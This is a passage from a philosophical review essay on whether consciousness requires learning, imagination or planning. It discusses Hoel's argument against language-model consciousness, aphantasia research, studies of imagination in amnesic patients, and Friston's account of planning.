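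Amnesia makes the stronger claim doubtful. Birch and colleagues report that damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, and they expect it to impair the other four kinds of learning to some extent. Yet patients with this damage can say what they see. If one of them saw a light but couldn't learn that it predicted a puff of air a second later, she would have the experience without one of the five kinds of learning. Birch and colleagues could answer that the light still reaches the mechanisms that make up consciousness, and that the damage affects only how she stores what she learns. That seems reasonable, but they would then be conceding that someone can have the experience without the learning.

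### Hoel's dilemma

The argument in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) starts from what it takes to test a theory of consciousness. Suppose researchers think that a person sees red whenever a certain group of neurons fires in a loop. They scan a woman's brain, find the loop active, and predict that she is seeing red. She says "I see red", and they infer from her words that she is. Hoel treats the prediction and the inference as separate functions, each of which maps data about a system to an experience. The prediction uses data about the system's workings, while the inference uses its reports or other behaviour. If the predicted and inferred experiences differ, that counts against the theory.

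The researchers could replace the woman with a system that responds to everything exactly as she would but has no loops inside. They would still infer that it sees red, because it says so, but their theory would imply that it doesn't. If they could make the same replacement for every experience, all their predictions would fail. Hoel, building on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner, concludes that such a theory is false and that no experiment is needed to show this.

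These replacements are possible in principle, at least for artificial systems. Mathematicians have shown that an artificial neural network with loops can be "unfolded" into one in which signals travel only forwards, without changing its outputs. An even simpler replacement is a lookup table, which lists every possible input next to the right output.

A theorist could avoid these mismatches by judging consciousness only by behaviour. If whatever behaves like a conscious being *is* conscious, then the replacement is conscious too, and the prediction always agrees with the inference. But no experiment could refute this theory, because its predictions restate the evidence. Hoel calls such theories trivial. The Kleiner-Hoel dilemma is that a theory of consciousness seems bound to be either false in advance or trivial.

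Hoel applies the dilemma to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in the models he discusses they stay fixed while people use it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A lookup table, or a simple network with a single hidden layer, could give the same outputs as the language model, at least to a very close approximation.
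2. Researchers can infer whether the model is conscious only from its outputs.
3. A theory that counts the model as conscious must either count the lookup table as conscious or not.
4. If it does, it depends only on outputs, so it is trivial.
5. If it doesn't, the replacement changes its prediction but not the inference, so it is false.
6. A true theory of consciousness is neither trivial nor false in advance.
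7. So no true theory counts the model as conscious, and the model isn't conscious.

### How learning might get round the dilemma

The same argument seems to apply to people, since one can imagine a lookup table that behaves like a person. Hoel questions whether anyone could build one, but he mainly suggests that people, unlike a fixed table, learn.

Suppose a monkey eats a blue berry, falls ill, and refuses the next blue berry. A table that pairs "blue berry" with "eat" will give the same output every time, so it can't replace the monkey in any experiment that tests learning. No system that Hoel calls static can replace a learner. A static system always gives the same output for the same input, apart from random variation and changes that inputs didn't cause.

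One way to improve the table is to give it the monkey's whole history each time, so that it pairs "blue berry" with "eat" but "blue berry, illness, blue berry" with "refuse". Hoel objects that this table receives a different kind of input from the monkey, which receives only a berry. Another way is to keep replacing the table as the monkey learns. But somebody would have to keep watching the monkey to know which table to use next, so the tables could never take the monkey's place in an experiment.

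Hoel also has to show that a theory based on learning isn't trivial. He points out that an animal can learn something without showing it. Two monkeys might behave identically today even though only one is changing inside, so a theory based on those changes can make predictions that don't simply follow from behaviour.

These two parts of the argument conflict somewhat. To avoid triviality, Hoel needs cases in which the prediction differs although the behaviour is the same, but such cases are how replacements refuted the other theories. He can answer that refuting a theory takes a replacement that works everywhere, not just occasional mismatches. His argument then depends heavily on whether such a replacement for a learner is possible.

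It may be. The longer table could be put in a box with a recorder that stores each input as it arrives. The box would receive berries, as the monkey does, and look up the whole recorded history. If there were ten possible inputs and the box had to handle five in a row, the table would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 rows. A table for a human life would be absurdly large, but finite if people could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a lifetime.

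This box isn't static by Hoel's definition, because its response to a blue berry changes with experience. He allows that a replacement may learn through changes to its internal memory. But then the dilemma returns, because a theory looks trivial if it counts the box as conscious for behaving like a learner, and it faces the same mismatch as before if it doesn't.

Hoel admits he hasn't shown that every replacement for a learner is impossible. He suggests that brains might learn without reading from and writing to a separate memory, in which case a table with a recorder wouldn't be a fair replacement. This may be true of brains, but then his requirement would be more specific than learning.

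### Learning at every moment

People don't seem to learn much when they stare at a wall, so Hoel needs a further argument that learning must never stop while a person is conscious. Suppose a woman stops learning for one second at noon. A static system could replace her during that second without changing her behaviour. A theory that classifies her as conscious at noon must either classify the static system as conscious too, which makes the theory trivial, or classify it differently, which produces a mismatch. Hoel concludes that a theory based on learning can't classify a person as conscious at any moment when they aren't learning.

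The argument relies on a replacement that lasts only a second. Elsewhere Hoel says it is unclear whether partial replacements refute a theory, and he confines his argument to universal ones. Someone could test a theory on people who are learning and then apply it to a moment when they aren't. Similarly, a doctor who has learned what a broken rib looks like on an X-ray from patients who complain of pain can recognise one in a patient who is asleep. Hoel mentions testing a theory only under favourable conditions, but he thinks such a theory would really be two theories, one of which would fail.

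He also offers some evidence that brains change all the time. Some cells in the hippocampus can come to represent a place after a single visit, and connections in the brain can change substantially within seconds. He suggests that an experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience at all. This is close to Richet's view, and James's reply applies here too, since an experience could happen without leaving a trace.

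### Must a true theory be testable in this way?

Even if every step of the argument about replacements works, the argument shows only that no informative, testable theory counts a fixed language model as conscious. To conclude that the model isn't conscious, Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false, since otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. He says that readers who reject this assumption can replace "non-conscious system" with "system for which there are no non-trivial theories". That conclusion is much weaker, because something can exist without a testable theory of it. For example, Julius Caesar may have dreamed on his last night, though nobody has a testable theory of what he dreamed.

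*Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* makes a similar objection by comparing consciousness with computation. We might define a system as computing something whenever its states correspond in the right way to the steps of a calculation. This definition leaves scientists no further theory to refute, but nobody concludes that computers don't compute. The comparison works if we can define consciousness in the same way. Many people think we can't, and they may be right, but Hoel would need to argue for that, because his dilemma was supposed to hold on any view of consciousness.

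An earlier post by the same author, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, argues that Hoel has ruled out two views by assumption. The first is that "experience" is just a name for whatever causes people to report experiences and do the other things we associate with them. The second is that the mind is not physical but changes what happens in the brain, so a sufficiently good brain scan could detect its effects. A commenter who appears to be Hoel replies that both positions are extreme and would imply that language models aren't conscious anyway.

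The first half of this reply is fair, since an argument that ruled out all but two unusual views would still be impressive. The second half is doubtful, because if experience is whatever plays a certain causal role, then a language model has experience if something in it plays that role, and Hoel's argument doesn't show whether anything does.

### Is behaviour the only evidence?

The second step of Hoel's argument lets researchers use only a model's outputs to infer whether it is conscious. We don't normally restrict ourselves like this. Someone who learned that her pen friend was a lookup table would probably stop thinking he was lonely, even though his letters would read the same as before. She would be right to treat his workings as evidence. Similarly, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* says that if human reports of experience turned out to depend on a particular brain circuit,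 finding the same circuit in a corgi would be good evidence that the corgi is conscious.

If researchers can use evidence like this, the mismatch is much weaker evidence against a theory. A theory that counts the woman as conscious but not the table conflicts with what they would infer from the table's behaviour, but that behaviour may be misleading. Hoel treats the lookup table as a clear example of a system that isn't conscious, so it seems odd to reject a theory for implying the same.

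Hoel considers a related reply, that researchers should test theories only on humans and ignore what replacements say. He objects that this protects theories artificially, and that anyone who makes this reply can't then use a language model's conversation as evidence that it is conscious. But researchers can treat behaviour as evidence without trusting it completely. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, points out that a model trained on human descriptions of feelings would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its words are therefore weaker evidence than the same words from a person.

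### Where a conversation is stored

A chatbot with fixed weights can still respond to what a user told it five minutes ago, because the program gives the model the whole conversation each time it produces more text. The text a model can take in at once is its "context window", which Hoel counts as external memory. The model is like the table that receives the monkey's history, since the same conversation always gives the same probabilities for the next word. A person doesn't have to reread a conversation before adding to it.

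This is a real difference, but whether the memory is external depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The weights alone are static, but a system that also includes the stored conversation can give different answers to "What did I just say?" at different times, so it isn't static by Hoel's definition. We could draw a similar boundary inside a person by treating her hippocampus as a store outside her visual system, but nobody thinks this would affect whether she is conscious. So Hoel needs a reason why one boundary is the right one.

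Khadangi, of the University of Luxembourg, tries to draw boundaries with his "causal liability" theory, which has four conditions. Each state of a process must arise physically from its earlier states, and the process itself must settle between alternatives. How it settles between them must affect how it settles between later alternatives. The consequences must also stay within the same continuing process, so that a copy can't take them over. Khadangi proposes that anything meeting all four conditions is a candidate for consciousness, and he makes the stronger conjecture that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for minimal consciousness.

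The third condition is less demanding than continual learning as people usually understand it. Khadangi says that a passing state, such as one held in working memory, is enough if it affects a later choice, even if the brain soon returns almost to its previous state. He also denies that continual learning is sufficient, because a learning system might keep stopping and handing its saved state to a replacement.

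His experiments on language models illustrate both points. In eight models, he forced a choice between the two most likely next pieces of text and compared what happened inside the model afterwards. Eight steps later, the difference between the two branches was still roughly a third of its original size. So a system can carry the effects of a choice forward without changing its weights. In another experiment, he stopped a running program and started a new one from its saved state. In all 12 trials the new program matched the original exactly, although by his criteria it wasn't the same continuing process.

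These results show that researchers can measure some of the relations in the theory, but as Khadangi says, they provide no evidence that the models are conscious. Hoel's dilemma also applies to his conjecture, which implies that two systems could behave identically although only one is conscious. Khadangi accepts that behaviour can't settle such a case, and wants researchers to combine behavioural evidence with brain measurements and other evidence, starting with humans and other animals. If that is legitimate, the second step of Hoel's argument against fixed systems fails, but otherwise the dilemma is a serious problem for Khadangi's conjecture.

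### Is amnesia a counterexample?

Patients with severe amnesia can still learn. LSJ's viola playing shows that practice changed her brain in some lasting way, and H.M. learned new skills. So neither patient is a counterexample to the claim that a conscious being must be able to learn something.

Hoel's requirement is stricter, because it concerns exercise and not just capacity. LSJ might have learned during her viola practice but not while she was looking at a picture of a kettle. Whether she is a problem for Hoel depends on what counts as learning:

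| What learning means | Does LSJ meet the requirement at every conscious moment? | Does a chatbot with fixed weights meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any change that affects a later response, even seconds later | Probably, since she can follow a conversation | Yes, if the stored conversation is part of the system |
| A lasting change in the connections that process information | Unknown | No |

On the broad reading, the learning requirement is close to a requirement for retention or working memory, and Hoel can exclude chatbots only by insisting that their memory is external. On the narrow reading, he can exclude them easily, but he needs evidence that every human experience produces a lasting change, and learning a viola piece over several weeks doesn't show that.

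An experience that left no lasting change in the brain would be a counterexample to the narrow reading. The surgical patients who squeezed a hand to signal pain and later remembered nothing may not have had such an experience, because the researchers tested only the patients' recall. The operation may have left some other trace, such as an unexplained dislike of the anaesthetist's voice. Hoel's point about hidden learning implies that a change might even have no visible effect on behaviour.

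Preventing the changes directly would be more convincing. Suppose a drug stopped all lasting changes in a woman's brain for ten minutes, without disturbing its moment-to-moment activity. If she described a series of pictures normally and said that a pinprick hurt, she would probably be conscious, and the narrow requirement would be false. Her becoming unresponsive would support the requirement only if researchers could show that the drug hadn't disturbed anything else.

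Khadangi describes a similar test of his own theory. Researchers would preserve a person's perception, working memory and reports, but prevent her choices from affecting later ones. If people still showed every sign of consciousness, he would give up the claim that causal liability is necessary. But he also says working memory can be enough to meet his third condition, so someone whose working memory still guided what she did next would meet it.

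The broad version of Hoel's requirement has the same difficulty. Anyone who can answer a question has been changed by hearing it, so nobody who reports an experience could be a counterexample. To find a counterexample, researchers would need evidence of experience that doesn't depend on answers, such as a brain signature they had already checked in people who can answer questions.

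## Imagination

Memory and learning concern what has already happened to a creature, while imagination also lets it represent things that never happen. McKenzie and Aleksander both think that nothing is conscious without imagination, but this could mean at least three things:

1. Perception itself involves imagination.
2. A conscious creature must be able to form mental images.
3. A conscious creature must be able to represent what is not the case.

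Suppose a woman looks at her front door and sees a solid object. Light reaches her only from its front surface, so some philosophers think that seeing it as solid already takes imagination. If she shuts her eyes and pictures the door painted red, she forms a mental image. She can also suppose, without picturing anything, that her son has left the door unlocked when in fact he hasn't. McKenzie needs the claim that consciousness requires this last kind of imagination, because McKenzie's creatures use imagination to work out what would happen if they acted. The best-known philosophical arguments, however, are for the claim that consciousness requires the first kind, which is involved in seeing the door as solid.

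### Kant and Strawson on perception

In a footnote to the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls imagination "a necessary ingredient of perception itself". He thought psychologists had missed this because they assumed that the senses both supply and combine impressions.

Kant's argument relies on what he calls the synthesis of reproduction. One of his examples is drawing a line in thought. Someone who lost the first part of the line while drawing the second would never have the thought of a whole line. The same seems true of a person who runs her eyes along a row of houses:

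1. She takes in the row one part at a time.
2. If she lost each part on moving to the next, she would never perceive a whole row.
3. So she must reproduce the earlier parts while she takes in the later ones.
4. Imagination is the power to represent something that is not present to the senses.
5. So perceiving the row requires imagination.

The first three steps resemble the argument about hearing *re* after *do*, and they face the same objection from the extensional view, on which the parts need not all be present to her at one moment. The fourth step depends on how the word "imagination" is used. Husserl thought retention played a similar role, but he refused to call it imagination.

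Kant may have meant more by imagination than retention. Matherne (2015) explains that for Kant, imagination also acts in perception as a "faculty of illustration", which forms an image of an object from different sides and points of view. Scholars disagree about how much thought this takes. On a common reading, concepts guide the imagination as it combines representations. Sethi argues instead that the reproductive imagination follows its own laws of association, and that the understanding then recognises some of the combinations as necessary. If Sethi is right, an animal with associations but no concepts could presumably still combine representations.

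P. F. Strawson developed Kant's idea in his essay "Imagination and Perception" (1970). He thinks that to see a sleeping dog as a dog is to see it as something that could move and bark. Someone who recognises it as the dog she met yesterday also sees it in a way that depends on that meeting. So past and merely possible perceptions are, in Strawson's phrase, "alive in" her present one. He attributes this to imagination, because imagination makes absent things present to the mind.

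The argument offers a solution to the problem of perceptual presence. *Perceptual knowledge, representation and imagination* describes this problem as how people can experience an object as having properties that their senses aren't giving them, such as the far side of a door. The paper credits the solution to Kant, and later versions to Strawson and Wilfrid Sellars. *Infusing Perception with Imagination* (Brown, 2018) lists several more recent defenders, and Robert Briscoe as a critic. One defender, Pendlebury, argues in *The Role of Imagination in Perception* (1996) that imagination enters at a more basic level than Strawson allows, because it builds sense experiences out of sense impressions before any concepts apply.

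Even if Kant and Strawson are right, they use "imagination" for a process within perception. The woman who sees the sleeping dog doesn't usually picture it barking. The process could shape what she sees even if she couldn't picture a dog with her eyes shut or suppose that this one is a fox. So their arguments don't support the claim that a conscious creature must be able to form mental images, or that it must be able to represent what is not the case.

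They may not cover all experience either. Strawson's examples are perceptions of lasting objects that someone recognises, and a newborn might feel a pinprick without recognising it as anything. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *Strawson on Kant*, Strawson says that any experience at all would require "concepts, recognition, some span of memory". Anyone who thinks the newborn feels the pinprick will want an argument for this claim. Pendlebury's version covers all sense experience, but imagination in Pendlebury's sense is even less like picturing a red door.

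### People who can't form mental images

The second claim is easier to test. Descartes thought he would remain the same mind without imagery, and some people seem to live without it. In *The diversity of consciousness*, Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026) define aphantasia as the absence or near-absence of mental imagery. Most people with it can't remember ever having had images, but others lost them after an injury, illness or trauma.

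Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a questionnaire that asks people to form sixteen mental images, such as a friend's face or a sunrise, and rate each from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Total scores therefore range from 16 to 80. In *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, 1.2% of 3,049 people had aphantasia and another 3% had very faint imagery. In a combined sample of 9,063 people, the figures were 0.9% and 3.3%. Both pairs add up to 4.2%, within the 3–5% that Monzel and colleagues give when they count faint imagery as aphantasia.

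A low questionnaire score might only mean that someone describes her images modestly, so researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on people's descriptions. One uses binocular rivalry, as Hesse and Tsao's experiment with macaques did. If a person imagines one of the two rival patterns beforehand, she becomes more likely to see that one. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* reports that people with ordinary imagery saw the pattern they had imagined in 61.3% of trials. The 14 people with aphantasia did so in 52.6%, which was not distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The aphantasia group had averaged 16.57 on the questionnaire, compared with 62.94 for the other group.

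Bodily reactions support the same conclusion. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine a bright light, and they tend to shrink more when the imagery is more vivid. Monzel and colleagues also describe an experiment that measured sweating. Frightening descriptions had a stronger effect on people with imagery than on people without it, but frightening pictures affected both groups alike. This suggests that people with aphantasia reacted less only when they would have had to supply the images themselves, not because they were less fearful in general.

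These tests are better at showing that a group lacks imagery than at measuring how much imagery one person has. Monzel and colleagues report that, among people with ordinary imagery, those who rate their images as more vivid don't show a larger effect in binocular rivalry.

People with aphantasia can't form vivid visual images at will, but they still see, taste and feel pain, so consciousness doesn't require that ability. On average they describe past events in less detail than other people, though no less accurately, and many report no difficulties in daily life.

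Someone who thinks that consciousness requires imagery could reply that people with aphantasia might still imagine sounds or smells. Some do, but only about 10% say that they lack visual imagery alone. Most report that imagery is faint or absent in several or all of their senses. Very faint imagery might also be enough to meet the requirement. The best counterexamples are therefore people who have never had imagery in any sense, and they are much rarer than the figure of 4.2% suggests.

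### Images that nobody experiences

The philosopher Bence Nanay suggests that some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. A brain-imaging study by Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, appears to support him. They recorded activity in the primary visual cortex while people tried to imagine things. They used decoding, in which a computer program learns to identify from a person's brain activity what she is seeing or imagining.

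In people with ordinary imagery, seeing something and imagining it produce partly similar brain activity, so a program trained on activity from one can predict the content of the other fairly well. In people with aphantasia, Chang and colleagues found activity related to what they were trying to imagine, although they experienced no image. This activity didn't resemble the activity produced by seeing the same thing. Chang and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex holds a representation with "less or transformed sensory information". UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a statement from one of the researchers' universities, goes further and says that any images produced remain unconscious.

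Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, reply that this shouldn't count as imagery. They think an unconscious image should occur in the relevant sensory system, vary with what the person is imagining, and resemble the activity involved in perceiving that thing. Chang's results meet the first two conditions but not the third, so on this view the activity carries information about the imagined thing without being a faint image of it.

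Scholz also thinks that unconscious images should have the same effects as conscious ones. According to *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, researchers use binocular rivalry partly to check whether people with aphantasia have images in their early visual areas without being aware of them. If they did, the images should influence which pattern they see. The figure of 52.6% gives little sign of this, though a small effect is hard to rule out with 14 people. Someone who agrees with Nanay could answer that unconscious images are too weak to have much effect, but then it would be harder to find evidence that they exist.

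The evidence so far favours Scholz, at least for images formed on purpose. But even if Nanay were right, the claim that consciousness requires imagery would be doubtful. The required images would be ones that the person never experiences, and it is unclear why she would need them to taste coffee. Finding them in everyone who tastes coffee wouldn't show that they are needed, because they might only accompany consciousness.

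### Are dreams imagined or perceived?

Many people with aphantasia say they have visual dreams. This could make them weaker counterexamples to the claim that consciousness requires imagination, because someone who sees a beach in a dream may be able to form images, just not at will.

Monzel and colleagues say there is some evidence that aphantasia leaves dream images intact, but that researchers still debate it. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports Krempel and Monzel's view that there is no solid evidence that people with aphantasia keep any involuntary imagery. One difficulty is that people describe their dreams after waking up. A woman with aphantasia who dreamed of a beach can't picture it the next day to check whether she saw it, so she has to remember that the dream was visual without being able to visualise it.

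Suppose that she does have visual dreams. Whether she is a counterexample depends on what dreaming is:

| If dreaming is | A woman with aphantasia who has visual dreams | The claim that consciousness requires the ability to form images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagining | Can form images, but not on purpose | Survives her case |
| More like perceiving | Has experiences that nothing outside her causes, but may never have imagined anything visually | Is in trouble, unless she has other imagery |

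There are reasons both for and against treating dreams as imagination. A dreamer who sees a beach can't be perceiving it in the ordinary sense, because her eyes are shut and the beach isn't there. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has argued that dreaming is imagining. On his view, a man who dreams of being chased by a lion no more believes in the lion than someone absorbed in a novel believes the story. But dreams are more like hallucinations in that they don't usually feel like something the dreamer is making up, and she can rarely change them as she could change an imagined door from green to red.

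Monzel and colleagues classify both dreams and hallucinations as involuntary imagery, which fits the broad definition of imagination as representing what one isn't now perceiving. But the definition doesn't show that dreaming and deliberately picturing a door use the same ability. If some people can do one and not the other, the two abilities must differ somewhere, though they may share the mechanism that produces images and differ only in what triggers it. Similarly, a person with a paralysed leg may have a normal knee reflex, because the muscles still work when her brain can't control them.

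Even if dreaming is imagining, relying on it makes the requirement much less plausible. The woman with aphantasia can't picture anything while she drinks her coffee. If she can taste it only because she is able to form images at night, then a stroke that ended her dreams would also stop her from tasting coffee, which seems very unlikely. To test the requirement directly, researchers could look for people who have never had imagery in any of the senses, awake or dreaming. If such people exist, dreaming can't be used to defend the requirement, even if it is imagining.

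Dreams show that an experience can consist largely of things that aren't there. This is some evidence that imagination can provide the content of consciousness, but not that consciousness requires imagination.

### Information generation theory

The third claim is that a conscious creature must be able to represent what is not the case. Aphantasia doesn't refute this, because people without imagery can still suppose that the last train has gone when it hasn't. A theory by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai supports something close to this claim. In *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* (2019), Kanai, Chang and colleagues propose that the core function of consciousness is to generate representations that may be detached from current sensory input.

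They begin with tasks that seem to require consciousness. One is trace conditioning. People seem to learn that a tone predicts a later puff of air only if they become aware of the connection, whereas they can learn it without awareness if the tone and the puff overlap. Another example is D.F., a patient with brain damage who couldn't say which way a slot was tilted but could post a letter through it. When researchers turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds, she failed. (Kanai and colleagues note that a later study questions this result.) They also mention planning, as when someone on a couch thinks about going to the kitchen to make coffee. Their argument goes roughly like this:

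1. People need consciousness to respond to something that has gone, or to act on something that hasn't happened yet.
2. In each case the brain has to generate a representation that its present input doesn't supply.
3. So the function of consciousness is to generate such representations.
4. Perhaps, then, anything that can generate them is conscious.

Steps 1 to 3 give what Kanai and colleagues call the weak version of their hypothesis, and step 4 gives the strong version, in which consciousness is identical to this kind of generation.

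Kanai and colleagues explain "generation" using a type of artificial neural network called an autoencoder. One half, the encoder, might compress a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a picture. Given a new list of numbers, the decoder can produce a face that nobody has photographed. They link consciousness with the decoder, and suggest that the corresponding process in the brain is higher areas sending predictions down to lower ones.

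They apply this to ordinary seeing too. When a woman looks at her brother, her brain generates a representation of his face, and signals from her eyes help fill in fine detail. When she imagines him, her brain lacks those signals, so the image is fainter. They speculate that dreams are vivid because no signals from the eyes interrupt the process. On this view, the same system produces perception, imagination and dreams, and it matters much less whether a dream counts as imagined or perceived.

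The theory thus combines the first claim about imagination with the third, but the two can imply different things about the same animal. Suppose a fish's brain generates a detailed representation of the worm in front of it, but can't represent a worm that isn't there. On Kanai and colleagues' account of seeing, the fish should experience the worm. But they also say that consciousness appeared with what Dennett calls Popperian creatures, which try out actions in an internal simulation before acting. The fish can't do that, so it should have no experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka avoid this conflict by holding that imagination evolved after minimal consciousness.

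Kanai and colleagues might answer that any brain able to generate a representation of the worm could also do so when the worm is absent, just as a decoder can run without an encoder. People with aphantasia make this doubtful, because they see normally but many seem unable to generate the same kind of sensory representation without input. If they generate one but don't experience it, as Nanay suggests, then generating it isn't enough to make its content conscious. If they generate none, even in dreams, then a person can be conscious without being able to generate sensory representations detached from present input. The theory could accommodate these cases if it counted suppositions as well as images, but Kanai and colleagues describe what the brain generates as sensory.

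### Testing the theory

The theory makes several predictions, though some are easier to test than others.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that rely on internally generated representations require consciousness | People who can respond after a delay to something they never consciously perceived |
| Choosing actions by using a model of the world requires consciousness | Someone who makes such choices without being conscious of what they are based on |
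| In the brain, experience comes from predictions sent down to lower areas | Experience without these predictions, or the predictions without experience |
| A machine that generates information in this way is conscious | Independent evidence that the machine has no experience |

Soto's and Trübutschek's experiments look like evidence against the first prediction, since participants answered questions about patterns and targets several seconds after failing to see them. Kanai and colleagues themselves cite Soto's study among the findings that working memory can occur without awareness. They could reply that the participants kept only a trace that they couldn't use flexibly, but they would then need to specify how much flexibility consciousness requires.

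The last prediction follows from the strong version. Kanai and colleagues accept that even a simple autoencoder might be conscious, but don't settle the question. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* denies that generating information is sufficient for consciousness. It proposes treating information generation as a "minimal unifying model", roughly a description of something that consciousness requires and that many theories can accept.

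A more basic problem is that the weak version of the theory doesn't imply that consciousness requires imagination. Even if certain tasks require consciousness, as the weak version holds, a creature unable to do them could still be conscious. Van Gulick's argument about planning has the same problem. Kanai and colleagues also use "consciousness" to mean being awake and able to report what one perceives, which is close to access consciousness, so we may learn little about pain from their examples. Only the strong version, which identifies consciousness with generating information, implies that a creature unable to generate information feels nothing, and the examples support that version much less.

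### Amnesic patients imagine a beach

Refuting the third claim would require a conscious creature that can't represent anything absent. Amnesic patients seem like good candidates because remembering and imagining use many of the same brain areas.

In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five men with damage to both hippocampi and ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ. They asked each man to imagine ten scenes and describe them in as much detail as possible. In one, he was lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Others included a pub, a castle and a possible event next weekend. The men had to invent each scene rather than describe a memory. A card on the desk reminded them of the scene, and the examiner checked that they hadn't forgotten the task.

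| Average score | Patients | Healthy men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall richness, from 0 to 60 | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| Statements about where things were | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Objects, people and animals mentioned | 4.94 | 6.49 |
| Descriptions of how things looked, sounded or felt | 4.12 | 5.64 |
| Thoughts, emotions and actions | 2.76 | 5.52 |
| How well the scene held together in space | 0.10 | 3.68 |
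| Own rating of the sense of being there, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 3.65 |

The patients' scenes were poorer on every measure except their own ratings. Several described their images as fragmented. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus provides a spatial setting that holds the details of an imagined scene together. They gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells that suited the scene, but he did no better, so a lack of ideas didn't seem to be the problem. The main scorer knew who the patients were, but a second scorer who didn't know checked two participants' descriptions and gave marks similar to the main scorer's.

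The results show that most of these patients imagined new experiences badly, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's title that they "cannot" do it. All five could describe something that wasn't there, and they felt present in their scenes about as strongly as the healthy men did. They also had normal language and perception, and nobody doubts that they were conscious. So their cases are evidence that consciousness doesn't require imagining rich, well-organised scenes, but it might still require being able to represent something absent.

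By contrast, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, reported no impairment in imagining the future. They tested five patients with damage to both hippocampi and one with more extensive damage to the medial temporal lobes. Race (2012) mentions that this kind of imagining may depend on regions outside the hippocampus, such as parts of the frontal and temporal cortex. Squire's patients may also have had different damage from Hassabis's, and the tasks differed too, since most of the scenes Hassabis used weren't about the patient's own future.

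Even within Hassabis's group, one patient, P01, could imagine normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes another man, Jon, who could also imagine normally, though his amnesia began early in life. Each man had lost about half the volume of both hippocampi, but scans showed activity in what remained. *Scene Construction in Amnesia* (Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire, 2012) considers two explanations for P01. His remaining hippocampal tissue may still work well enough, or he may imagine scenes without relying on his hippocampus. Either way, severe loss of episodic memory doesn't always bring a loss of imagination, so even if consciousness requires one, it may not require the other.

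If Hassabis is right about most such patients, people can be conscious with a badly damaged ability to imagine scenes. If Squire is right, the patients never lost that ability, so their cases can't be used to test whether consciousness requires it. Neither result gives an example of a conscious person who can't represent anything that isn't present.

Other people with amnesia come closer to lacking imagination. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that two patients, K.C. and D.B., seemed unable to imagine their own futures. When someone asked H.M. in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he answered, "whatever is beneficial", and seems to have had nothing particular in mind. But he understood that the question was about the future, so even he could represent something that wasn't present.

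## Planning

H.M. understood that there would be a next day, but he hadn't chosen anything to do in it. Planning involves choosing what to do as well as imagination, and some choices are much more demanding than others.

| Grade of planning | What it takes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed action | Acting because one expects a result, and stopping if one no longer wants it | A man goes to the fridge for milk, and turns back when he hears that it has gone sour |
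| Comparing outcomes | Representing the results of at least two actions before taking either | He works out whether the bus or the train would get him to the hospital sooner |
| Projecting oneself | Imagining oneself living through a result | He pictures himself in the waiting room, an hour early and nervous |

The last grade differs from the one before it in kind, not just in difficulty. The man can compare train times without picturing a waiting room, and he can daydream about next summer without choosing anything.

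### Friston's umbrella

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that consciousness requires at least the second grade of planning. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), he asks how a vegan differs from a virus.

Living things keep returning to a small set of states, whereas a drop of ink in water soon disperses. A person's temperature stays near 37 degrees, and she has breakfast most mornings. Friston uses "surprise" to mean how improbable a state is for a given kind of creature, whether or not the creature feels surprised. Anything that stays alive must on average keep its surprise low, and he argues that we can describe anything that does this as inferring the causes of what it senses. In this sense, both viruses and natural selection make inferences.

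Friston doesn't want to call viruses or natural selection conscious, so he also requires a conscious system to have a model with "temporal thickness", which covers some of the past and future as well as the present. The system can then infer the consequences of actions it hasn't taken.

Suppose a woman is about to leave home under dark clouds. Let p(o) be the probability of an outcome o for a creature like her. The surprise of that outcome is −log₂ p(o), measured in bits. If she is dry 7/8 of the time and soaked 1/8 of the time, being soaked has a surprise of 3 bits and being dry about 0.19 bits. To get the expected surprise of an action, she multiplies the surprise of each outcome by its probability given that action and adds the results.

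| Action | Chance of getting soaked | Expected surprise, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 10% | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.47 |
| Leave it at home | 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 1.60 |

She takes the umbrella. A creature whose model covered only the present could do nothing about the rain until it was getting wet. (In Friston's full theory, reducing uncertainty also counts in an action's favour, so she might check the forecast first.)

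The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every living thing keeps its surprise low, and so makes inferences in Friston's sense.
2. Viruses do this without being conscious, so consciousness requires something more.
3. Some creatures also choose actions by their expected surprise.
4. To do this, a creature needs a model of the future in which it is the one acting.
5. Such a creature acts for a purpose and has beliefs about what it is like to act.
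6. So creatures with such a model are conscious, and creatures without one are not.

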